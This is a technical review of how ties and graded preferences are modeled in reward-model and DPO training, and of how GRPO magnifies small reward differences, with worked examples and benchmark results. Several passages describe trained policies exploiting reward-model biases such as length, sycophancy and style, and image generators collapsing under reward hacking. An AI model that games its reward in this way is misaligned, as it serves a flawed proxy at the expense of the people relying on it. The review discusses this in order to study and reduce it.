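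Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made its results worse on all three tasks, which supports the common practice of discarding them, as the developers of Llama 3 did with pairs of similar responses. With the tied pairs included, the tie-aware versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy. This is useful if drift gives a policy more room for reward hacking. In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added that their methods improved on DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

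The difference was clearest on new pairs. For translations to which BLEURT gave nearly equal scores, a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs produced score differences with a standard deviation of 13.2, large enough to imply near certainty that one translation was better. The Rao–Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. It also identified 72% of ties, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO, but was less accurate on clear pairs (75% versus 87%).

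A tie label has a slightly odd meaning in DPO. The scores measure change relative to the reference policy, so equal scores mean that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities should stay the same as under that policy. If the reference policy writes one of two equally good responses ten times as often as the other, a tie label trains the new policy to keep doing so.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, tested another Rao–Kupper version of DPO on two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. They drew 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores responses, counted equal scores as ties, and varied the share of ties from 0% to 30%. On MT-Bench, which grades chat responses out of 10, the results for Mistral were:

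| Share of ties in the training data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| Tie-aware DPO | 6.74 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.24 |

Tie-aware training scored higher in every column, but both methods got worse as ties replaced clear pairs. Its advantage was largest with no ties, where the methods differ only in the wider margin it requires for winners, so a good part of the benefit seems to come from that margin. Llama's tie-aware score, however, was highest when ties made up 20% of pairs (6.91, compared with 6.74 without ties).

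Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Including ties, as 17% of the pairs, raised the tie-aware policy's accuracy in predicting held-out preferences from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered ordinary DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. These results favor modeling ties, but on MT-Bench ties raised the scores of both methods, from 5.52 to 5.83 for the tie-aware version and from 5.50 to 5.71 for ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO has to treat one of two tied responses as the winner, so its improvement is hard to explain, which makes differences of this size less convincing.

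Liu and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence for modeling ties than their win rates suggest. In a simulation, a reward model with the Rao–Kupper tie formula estimated strengths slightly more accurately than a Bradley–Terry model, which was expected because the labels followed the Rao–Kupper model.

They also proposed a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, it uses the bias formula to convert the current score difference into a larger "true" one and puts that into the Bradley–Terry loss. As described, this appears to make the bias worse. The loss then reaches its minimum at a smaller score difference, so in the worked example training would settle at a strength of 0.58, even further from 1 than the uncorrected 0.77. A correct version would put the shrunken difference into the loss. The correction still raised the accuracy of a very small model from 53% to 60%,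 and a larger model trained with it, Pythia-2.8B, beat ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one LLM judge and 54% according to another. Perhaps the method helps by making updates gentler.

For their main test, Liu and colleagues used two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons, and trained Pythia-2.8B on different mixtures of tied and clear pairs. The tie-aware policy's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties and was greatest when every pair was a tie. But in DPO the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so all its score differences start at zero, where the tie loss has no slope. A policy trained only on ties should therefore hardly change, so the all-ties condition compares an essentially untrained policy with one trained on choices between responses an LLM considered equal. The result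 shows that training on such choices can do harm, which is a good reason to leave them out, but not that the policy learns anything from ties.

### Both good or both bad

Neither tie model distinguishes two excellent responses from two terrible ones, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. The distinction matters a great deal when training a policy, because a developer wants to make excellent responses more likely and terrible ones less likely.

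*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) lets labelers declare a tie when the difference between two responses is too small for them to detect, and sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad." It introduces several training objectives that steer the policy towards high-reward responses while limiting unreliable updates. With this method, labels from small language models produced better-aligned policies than forced choices by larger models or human experts. The paper concludes that accounting for the differences a labeler can't detect matters more than using a more capable labeler.

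This conclusion is plausible for nearly equal pairs, where a stronger judge would find little difference. But the main comparison combines the option to tie with the good/bad sorting and the new objectives, so on its own it doesn't show how much the option contributes. A judge who says "both bad" also gives information about the absolute quality of the responses, which a forced choice doesn't provide even when the judge is an expert.

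A similar result is possible without ties. Afzali et al. (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, weighted each training pair by a weak language model's confidence in its verdict. With 20% of the human labels, their method outperformed ordinary DPO with all of them. Both methods made cheap labels more useful by identifying which ones to discount.

The wording of the options matters if developers want to use "both bad" as a training signal. In a human evaluation by Sun and colleagues, annotators could mark two responses as equally good, but "both bad" shared a button with "cannot judge". The shared button is adequate for excluding pairs from a comparison of methods, but in training it would penalize responses that an annotator merely found too hard to assess.

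### Inferring ties from forced choices

Most existing datasets have no tie labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tries to infer them during training. It treats the recorded label of each pair as correct ("clean"), reversed ("flip") or uninformative ("tie"), and divides a total weight of 1 among these states. If the policy's score difference strongly agrees with the label, most of the weight goes to "clean". If it strongly disagrees, the weight shifts to "flip", and a middling value raises the weight of "tie". The loss uses these weights to combine three terms, which respectively reinforce the label, reverse it and pull the two scores together. The policy's score differences carry little information early in training, so the method starts as ordinary DPO and introduces the corrections later.

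"Tie" here covers two good responses, two bad ones, and pairs on which the policy has no clear signal yet. Cho and colleagues also measure each score difference relative to the recent average, so the tie weight is highest for pairs with an average difference rather than zero difference.

When they replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose scores were equal, their method beat ordinary DPO trained on the same data 68.5% of the time, up from 58.3% without the replacement. RE-PO, a rival method for noisy labels, won 51.6% of the time at the same share of ties. In their ablation, however, most of the gain came from the "flip" state. On the original data, the full method averaged a 59.0% win rate over four benchmarks with a small model. The average fell to 57.6% without the tie state and to 51.6% without the flip state.

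The method also has trouble recognizing pairs that people consider tied. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.08 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous and 0.10 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The difference is in the right direction, but a weight of 0.10 will do little to neutralize a pair.

### Ties as evidence about superficial features

Another argument for ties concerns what a reward model learns to reward. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argue that preference training makes AI systems give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in the training data. According to their theorems, this happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. A system that has learned to give weight to polish as well as quality may then make mistakes in situations where the two aren't correlated.

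Their remedy is to add pairs of equal true value. Suppose a reward model computes

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{quality} + w_2 \cdot \text{polish}$$

If two responses have the same quality but different polish, their scores differ by $w_2$ times the difference in polish. Training on a tie label penalizes that score difference, which shrinks $w_2$ and leaves $w_1$ unchanged. A developer who discards such pairs loses direct evidence that polish has no value in itself.

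Thornley and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model that had to choose between two hotels for a user. In a discussion of the work, they agreed that the method is limited by the judgment behind the tie labels. If the best available standard is what looks good after careful inspection, ties by that standard will reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance, but the system will still learn to satisfy the careful inspector. Ties could even be counterproductive if a hurried labeler declares two responses equal because they look equally good, when one contains a hidden error.

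### Do people really flip a coin?

The bias formula of Liu and colleagues assumes that raters break ties at random, with equal odds, but there is some evidence against this. In the evaluation of *SAM Audio* (2025), a system for isolating sounds in recordings, raters scored two outputs side by side and, if the scores tied, said which they preferred. Agreement between raters rose when this question was added, whereas random guesses should have lowered it. Some "ties" therefore hide a slight shared preference that a forced choice can recover.

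Raters who break ties the same way aren't necessarily responding to quality, though. If they construct a preference on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues describe, they may agree because they all favor the longer or more confident response.

This kind of tiebreak is worse than a coin flip because it can reverse the order of the scores. Suppose again that $\theta = 3$, and that 70% of would-be ties go to the longer response. If the longer response is worse by 0.3, it still wins 54% of the votes, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.17 higher than the shorter one. Collecting more votes won't fix this, and the ties can't be discarded because nobody recorded them. This reversal is a stronger argument for a tie button than the shrinkage that Liu and colleagues derived.

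### One tie parameter for everybody

Both tie models use a single parameter for all judges and prompts. Rao and Kupper's threshold describes how sharply a judge perceives differences, which surely varies from person to person. At least one annotator in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* never declared a tie, which implies a threshold of zero. A model with one shared threshold treats such an annotator's habit of always choosing as evidence of larger differences in quality.

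The case for varying the parameter by prompt is less clear. A single parameter can explain the extra ties that Tang and colleagues found on easy questions, because a model with one parameter already predicts more ties when both answers are correct. With only one vote per pair, researchers can't tell whether judges tolerate larger differences on a prompt or the responses to it are closer together.

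The exact value of $\alpha$ may not matter much for training a policy. Guo and colleagues found that performance changed little for values between 0.1 and 0.8. But the share of exactly equal pairs that judges are assumed to call ties ranges from 5% to 38% across those values, so the model's tie probabilities should not be taken at face value.

### Ties from language models

Several of these experiments used language models to label ties, and the models do so inconsistently. Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties, while Qwen, judging the same pairs, labeled 3,553, about four times as many. Even Qwen's figure is only about 2% of the dataset, far below the share of ties among Arena votes, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the responses differ.

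Ties from equal scores have a different weakness, since they depend on how finely the judge scores. In one UltraFeedback example from Guo and colleagues, two responses correctly state that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave both 8.5, which seems fair, but a widely used version of the dataset records the first as the winner. Equal scores can expose such arbitrary labels, but they can also hide a difference. UltraFeedback's overall score combines several criteria, so a response that is more truthful but less helpful than another may get the same total.

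## Graded preferences: how much better one response is

A tie is the midpoint of a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Ordinary comparisons record only which response is better, so a response preferred for having one fewer typo counts as much as one preferred for being true.

Many developers also ask labelers how much better the preferred response is, but they don't always use the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". Meta then treated the top two grades as the same and discarded every pair given either of the lower two.

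### What a grade means

HelpSteer2 used the same grades as HelpSteer3, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) explains how annotators were supposed to use them. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste between equally correct responses. "Much better" was for large differences, such as when only one answer was correct. The team left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences, but some still wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal. As in HelpSteer3, averaging the grades still produced zeros, in this case for 22% of the pairs.

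A grade could reflect how much better one response is, how confident the annotator is, or what share of people would agree. These usually go together, but not always. If two versions of a retirement toast differ only by a typo, nearly everyone would be confident that the clean one is better, but only slightly better. Which of these a grade is taken to measure depends on the training method.

### Three adjustments to the loss

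*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews three common ways of adding grades to the Bradley–Terry loss. In each, $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's.

Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin $m$ that depends on the grade:

$$-\log\sigma(d - m)$$

In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The resulting loss is the Rao–Kupper loss for a winner, with a different threshold for each grade. Each grade therefore represents a minimum difference in quality, in units that the developer chose in advance.

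Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$-m\log\sigma(d)$$

This has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the dataset three times. It requires no minimum gap, but it assumes that one "much better" pair should count as much as three "slightly better" pairs.

A team at Apple converted the grade into a probability $p$ that the winner is better, for example 95% for the strongest of four grades and 65% for the weakest:

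$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is a soft label. Splitting a tie in half is the special case $p = 0.5$.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap up when the gap is already 2. A negative number means training would shrink the gap.

| Label | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Better | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
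| Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.13 |

Of the three methods, only soft labels can train a reward model to narrow a gap that is too large, because they set a target gap for each grade (here 2.9, 1.7 and 1.1). With margins or scaling, a "slightly better" label still widens the gap, though less strongly, so a model that sees the pair often enough will still learn a large gap.

Scaling can also change which response scores higher when people disagree. Suppose 60 people find $A$ slightly better and 40 find $B$ much better. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scores $A$ higher by 0.41. The scaled loss gives $B$'s supporters a total weight of 120 and $A$'s supporters 60, so it scores $B$ higher by 0.69. This is an improvement if the 40 noticed a factual error, but not if they just use stronger language.

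Wang and colleagues compared the losses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better response, the model scored 91.5% with the ordinary loss, 91.5% with margins and 92.7% with scaling. Policies trained with the corresponding versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. These scores are indistinguishable, given a margin of error of about three points on each.

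Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a modest benefit from margins on HelpSteer3. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, DPO with margins beat ordinary DPO on 54.8% of 800 prompts, as judged by a reward model (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%). With a 1-billion-parameter policy, it won on 50.6%, which could easily be due to chance.

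### Learning where each grade begins

The margins, weights and probabilities in these losses are guesses that training does not correct. Afsharrad and colleagues replace them with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In this model, a judge perceives the true score difference plus random noise, and reports the band in which the result falls. Three grades in each direction, with a tie in the middle, make seven bands separated by six thresholds.

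With $d$ now standing for $r_A - r_B$, the probability of a verdict whose band runs from $l$ to $u$ is

$$P(\text{verdict}) = \sigma(u - d) - \sigma(l - d)$$

The two outermost bands extend to infinity. With just one band on each side of the tie, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and $A$ leads by 1. The probability of a tie is $\sigma(-0.5) - \sigma(-1.5)$, or 19.5%. The full set of probabilities is:

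| Verdict | Band | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ much better | below −3 | 1.8% |
| $B$ better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| $B$ slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| $A$ slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| $A$ better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| $A$ much better | above 3 | 11.9% |

The loss is the negative log probability of the judge's verdict. For "$A$ slightly better", it is lowest at $d = 1$, the center of the band, and rises if the gap grows beyond that. The grades therefore set targets for the gap, as they do with soft labels, but the reward model learns the thresholds from the data along with the scores.

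Without a further restriction, a reward model that puts every training pair in the correct band can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all scores and thresholds together. In the example, the probability of "$A$ slightly better" is 24.5%. Doubling the scores and thresholds leaves the pair in the same band but raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 98.7%. The model has learned nothing new about the responses, and no finite scores and thresholds minimize the loss. Contradictory labels would stop this growth, because a pair in the wrong band adds more loss as the scale increases, but a large model can memorize much of a small dataset, which leaves few pairs in the wrong band.

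Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. This also limits the scores, because they have to fit the bands. In their training runs, the thresholds settled with the penalty but kept growing without it.

### How much learned thresholds help

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base language models on each HelpSteer dataset and tested them on RM-Bench and RewardBench. The table shows their accuracies, averaged over the base models and benchmarks.

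| Method | Trained on HelpSteer2 | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 70.1% | 68.1% |
| Scaled | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Soft label | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 72.1% | 70.2% |
| Ordinal regression, separate thresholds | 68.7% | 66.5% |

The best version has symmetric thresholds, so that "$A$ is better" and "$B$ is better" are mirror images. It came first in 7 of the 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. Some wins were tiny. With Llama on HelpSteer3, for example, it scored 67.6% and scaling scored 67.3%. It lost clearly in other cases, such as with Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2, where it reached 76.8% on RewardBench and soft labels reached 80.7%. The version with separate thresholds did worse on average than margins or scaling, so a coherent probability model is not enough by itself. All these results come from single training runs.

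The main comparison also omits the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which makes it hard to tell how much the grades contribute. In a separate test on RewardBench, an ordinal model made 282 errors and an ordinary one made 433. When the models were wrong, the average gap in favor of the worse response was 0.5 for the ordinal model and 3.8 for the ordinary one. The difference in gaps overstates the improvement, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all scores small. Halving every score would halve the average gap without changing which responses the model prefers, and GRPO would remove the difference in scale anyway.

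The exact grades seem to matter little for picking the better response. When the team changed anywhere from a quarter to all of the labels by one grade, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels.

Predicting the grade itself was harder. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The team also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the three simpler losses, and none of these got more than 16.1% exactly right. About 21% of the held-out pairs are labeled zero, so always answering "tie" would have beaten all three.

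The model learned its middle, or "tie", band from those zeros, so the band covers pairs on which annotators narrowly disagreed. The method can represent ties, but it needs labels from annotators who had the option of marking a tie.

### The case for finer labels

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect grades to help. They convert each verdict into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and train on it as a soft label. Their only assumption about the annotators is that these numbers are right on average:

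$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = P(A \succ B)$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the share of the population that prefers $A$. The paper calls this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was within a pound of it.

Suppose 80% of people prefer $A$. If we force a choice and score a vote for $A$ as 1 and a vote against it as 0, the labels average 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. If we also allow ties and score them as 0.5, then 60% wins and 40% ties give the same average, but the variance is only 0.06. If every label were exactly 0.8, the variance would be zero. All three kinds of label lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but when data is limited, noisier labels contain more accidental patterns for the model to memorize.

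Liu and colleagues prove a version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. For any scale that satisfies their assumption, the complexity is no higher than for forced votes, so the bound on how far performance can drop from training data to new data is at least as tight.

By this standard, counting a tie as half a win is correct. Liu, Ge and Zhu treated it as a source of bias because they wanted to recover the underlying preference strength, whereas the wisdom-of-the-crowd argument concerns only the share of people who would choose each response. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider a separate tie probability unnecessary because a reward model only has to supply a training signal.

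Their experiments used simulated labels. A 27-billion-parameter reward model produced a preference probability for each pair in a dataset, and the team drew labels of different fineness from these probabilities. They then trained two small reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama (1B) | Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
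| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. On new pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, the differences were below one percentage point.

A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Between 0% and 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%, since a model can fit such data by giving every response the same score.

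The ties had a much larger effect on the models' confidence. Measured against the larger model's probabilities, Llama's average loss was 1.04 without ties and 0.33 with 25% ties. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so Llama's probabilities without ties were worse than a constant 50% guess, although it chose the better response 92% of the time.

These results are weak evidence about human grades because the team generated the labels to be right on average. Human grades can be wrong on average, as with the toast with a typo. Nearly 100% of people would prefer the clean version, but they would call it "slightly better", which a five-level scale might record as 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This would give the label a clear meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's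 preferences as well as judge the responses.

### The case for discarding grades

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that turning graded labels into plain wins can recover the correct ranking faster. They rank items with a counting method, which adds up either the grades or just the wins and losses. Their model has no ties, and it assumes that the difference in quality between two items affects how likely each is to win but not how strongly people express their verdict.

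Suppose 60% of judges prefer $A$. Whichever side they take, half of them say "slightly better" (1 point), 30% say "better" (2 points) and 20% say "much better" (3 points). Votes for $B$ count as negative. The reliability of the total depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the average vote divided by the variance:

| What is counted | Average | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of ranking $B$ first after 100 votes |
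|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.042 | about 2.1% |
| Grades | 0.34 | 3.38 | 0.034 | about 3.2% |

Using grades instead of counting wins makes the average 1.7 times as large but the variance 3.5 times as large, because a few emphatic votes can outweigh many mild ones. Xu and colleagues prove that with enough votes, the error rate from counting wins becomes negligible compared with that from using grades.

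This result depends on assuming that strength is unrelated to quality. In the ordinal regression model, emphatic verdicts for $A$ become more common as $A$'s lead grows. With thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a lead of 0.41, 60% of forced votes would again go to $A$. But after 100 votes, counting grades ranks $B$ first only about 1.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for forced votes. Removing the tie band raises the 1.1% only to 1.2%, so the absence of ties does not explain why grades are harmful in Xu and colleagues' model.

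The wisdom-of-the-crowd result also uses a different estimator, in which a mild grade moves a label from 1 towards 0.5 and reduces the variance. The counting method increases the variance because a strong grade moves a label from 1 to 3. If strength were unrelated to quality, soft labels would generally not average to the right share either, so the assumption behind the wisdom-of-the-crowd result would fail.

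Training a reward model with the scaled loss has the same weakness as counting. When many people judge one pair, the loss favors the response with the larger total of grades, as in the example of the 60 mild and 40 emphatic judges.

Xu and colleagues also tested their claim on MovieLens film ratings. They treated the difference between a user's ratings of two popular films as a grade and dropped equal ratings. Counting wins predicted other users' preferences more accurately than adding up the differences. But the test scored only the direction of each preference, which favors a method that estimates which film most users prefer. Adding up the differences estimates which film has the higher average rating, and that can be a different film.

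### Does a strong preference predict agreement?

If strength is informative, a strong preference from some annotators should predict what another will choose. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3. They held out one annotator's verdict at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. The held-out annotator chose the same winner in 96.4% of the 3,236 cases where the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases where it was higher.

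The perfect agreement probably comes from NVIDIA's filter, which removed pairs whose three closest annotations were more than two points apart. In HelpSteer2, NVIDIA measured this as the gap between the lowest and highest of the three. If it did the same in HelpSteer3, the filter would have removed any pair where one of the three annotators rated $B$ slightly better (−1) and another rated $A$ better (+2), because those ratings are three points apart. A held-out annotator could then disagree with the other two about which response was better only if both had said "slightly better". The filter would therefore have guaranteed 100% agreement at higher strengths, even if strength didn't predict agreement before filtering.

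For the same reason, the 96.4% does not measure how many people in general agree with a "slightly better" verdict, which a developer needs to know to choose a soft label. A better test would use the annotations from before the filtering, which contain far more disagreement. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that takes the grades into account, was 0.49 for the raw annotations and 0.84 after filtering.

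Other evidence that preference strength is informative is suggestive at best. In HelpSteer2, the grades have a 0.90 correlation with the differences between the two responses' helpfulness ratings, but the same annotators gave both. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, but the sample was very small.

### Comparing preferences with each other

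Even if strength is informative, one annotator's "better" may be another's "much better", and a single set of thresholds ignores this. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for $A$ over $B$ is stronger than the preference for $C$ over $D$, the second gap becomes the margin for the first:

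$$-\log\sigma\big((r_A - r_B) - (r_C - r_D)\big)$$

Training treats the second gap as a fixed number. Otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

Chittepu and colleagues tested a DPO version of this on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's scores to decide which preference was stronger. When each preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the method predicted held-out preferences about eight percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. It also beat a version of DPO that used the score differences themselves as margins. Choosing the pairs of preferences at random gave lower accuracy but better responses. When a language model decided which preference was stronger, only the responses improved. They did not test the method with human labelers, who would have to read four responses to answer each question.

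## Equal scores in policy training: less hacking or less signal

Better labels can train a reward model to treat two responses as about equally good, but a scalar model will still give them slightly different scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these small differences harm a policy trained on them. The paper calls a reward model oversensitive if it scores equally good responses differently, and proposes merging nearby scores into one value. But merging may also remove differences the policy could have learned from.

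### The argument for equal scores

The argument has four premises:

- Many prompts have several equally good responses.
- Reward models score those responses differently.
- The differences follow features that a policy can learn, such as style.
- Training exploits the differences.

Some prompts have many good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues use the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which they scored six correct answers and two wrong ones. One could object that even the six correct answers are not equally good, because most people who ask this want a singles champion. Equality is harder to establish for open-ended requests. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied requests for film recommendations on Reddit. An average of 5.3 people answered each request, and 88% of the titles suggested for a request were named by only one person.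 This shows that many answers are acceptable, but not that they are equally good.

The second premise almost always holds for a scalar model, so what matters is the size of the score differences, which can be large. Skywork V1, an openly available reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win one, −18.8, which is slightly higher than Farah's score.

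Only errors that follow a pattern across prompts give the policy something general to learn, since random differences would mostly cancel out. A reward model is a fixed function, and some of its errors do recur. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular language models. Other differences may be accidents of training. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues found that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs.

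There is good evidence that training exploits such patterns. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators trained on human-preference rewards collapsed into recurring styles, colors and templates. A KL penalty slowed the collapse, but the penalized runs showed similar hacking once they reached the same reward. Language models also lose variety. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GRPO training cut the average number of distinct answers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to a prompt from 5.3 to 2.1, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 32% to 49%. Some of the lost answers may have been worse than those that remained, so the loss of variety doesn't by itself show that the policy exploited differences between equally good responses.

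### How GRPO enlarges small gaps

GRPO makes oversensitivity worse because it rescales the rewards within each group. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99 have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 102, 101, 100 and 99 give the same advantages.

In a group of $G$ responses, the squared advantages add up to $G$ unless all the rewards are equal. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

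The table shows the results of applying the formula to the Wimbledon scores from ArmoRM, another open reward model. The last column shows what the advantages would be if every correct answer scored 1 and every wrong answer scored 0.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | ArmoRM score | Advantage | Advantage with correct answers tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | 0.084 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
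| Simona Halep | Women's singles | 0.074 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | 0.048 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | 0.042 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jack Sock | None | 0.035 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | 0.032 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | 0.031 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Martina Hingis | None | 0.031 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

The scores seem to follow fame more than correctness. All eight are within 0.053 of each other, but GRPO would still push the policy hard towards naming the singles champions, and it would discourage naming Farah or Cabal more than it would discourage naming Sock.

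Random errors also matter more when the gaps between scores are small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards are noisy and the update divides by their standard deviation, the policy update's squared error has a minimum inversely proportional to the reward variance. With the same noise, cutting the variance to a tenth makes that minimum ten times as large.

Li, Jiang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 40 people answered a request for films and the reward for a title is the share who named it. If one list in a group contains a title that a single person named and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, GRPO gives that title the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One training run with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a control on list length, trained normally, so the researchers regard the 40-fold enlargement as a worst case. An enlargement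 that large can't happen with rewards of 0 and 1. In a group of eight that contains both values, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of only about 1.5.

A simpler remedy is to leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between three popular algorithms to how they handle the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO skips groups in which it is zero. Without the division, the largest advantage in the first example is 0.015, and it would be 1.5 if the rewards were a hundred times as large. Li, Zhang and colleagues left out the division because it amplifies noise in a reward model's scores, and found that leaving it out improved quality and variety.

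If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This is the desired result when the responses differ only in style, but GRPO also gets no signal from a group in which every response is excellent. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) addresses this by adding imaginary responses with a reward of zero. With eight correct responses and one imaginary failure, each correct response gets an advantage of about 0.33. More imaginary failures would raise that number, but larger advantages did not improve performance.

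### Measuring oversensitivity

Viswanathan and colleagues judge a reward model by two probabilities. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, $r$ its score, and $\epsilon$ a tolerance below which a gap counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response gets a clearly higher score:

$$D(\epsilon) = P(r_A > r_B + \epsilon \mid u_A > u_B)$$

Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get scores within the tolerance:

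$$S(\epsilon) = P(|r_A - r_B| \le \epsilon \mid u_A = u_B)$$

Oversensitivity is $1 - S$. On the Wimbledon answers, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% at a tolerance of 3. Most benchmarks test only pairs in which one response is better, so they measure discriminative ability but not oversensitivity.

A reward model can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels, and the score equals the level plus an error between −0.5 and 0.5, with every error in that range equally likely. A better response then always gets the higher score, but two responses on the same level almost never get equal scores. For responses on adjacent levels, the two measures are

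$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \qquad\qquad S(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$$

With a tolerance of zero, $D$ is 1 and $S$ is 0, so their average is 1/2. A larger tolerance raises $S$ but lowers $D$, because two responses on different levels can have nearly equal scores. The average is highest, at 5/6, with a tolerance of 2/3, where $D$ is 7/9 and $S$ is 8/9.

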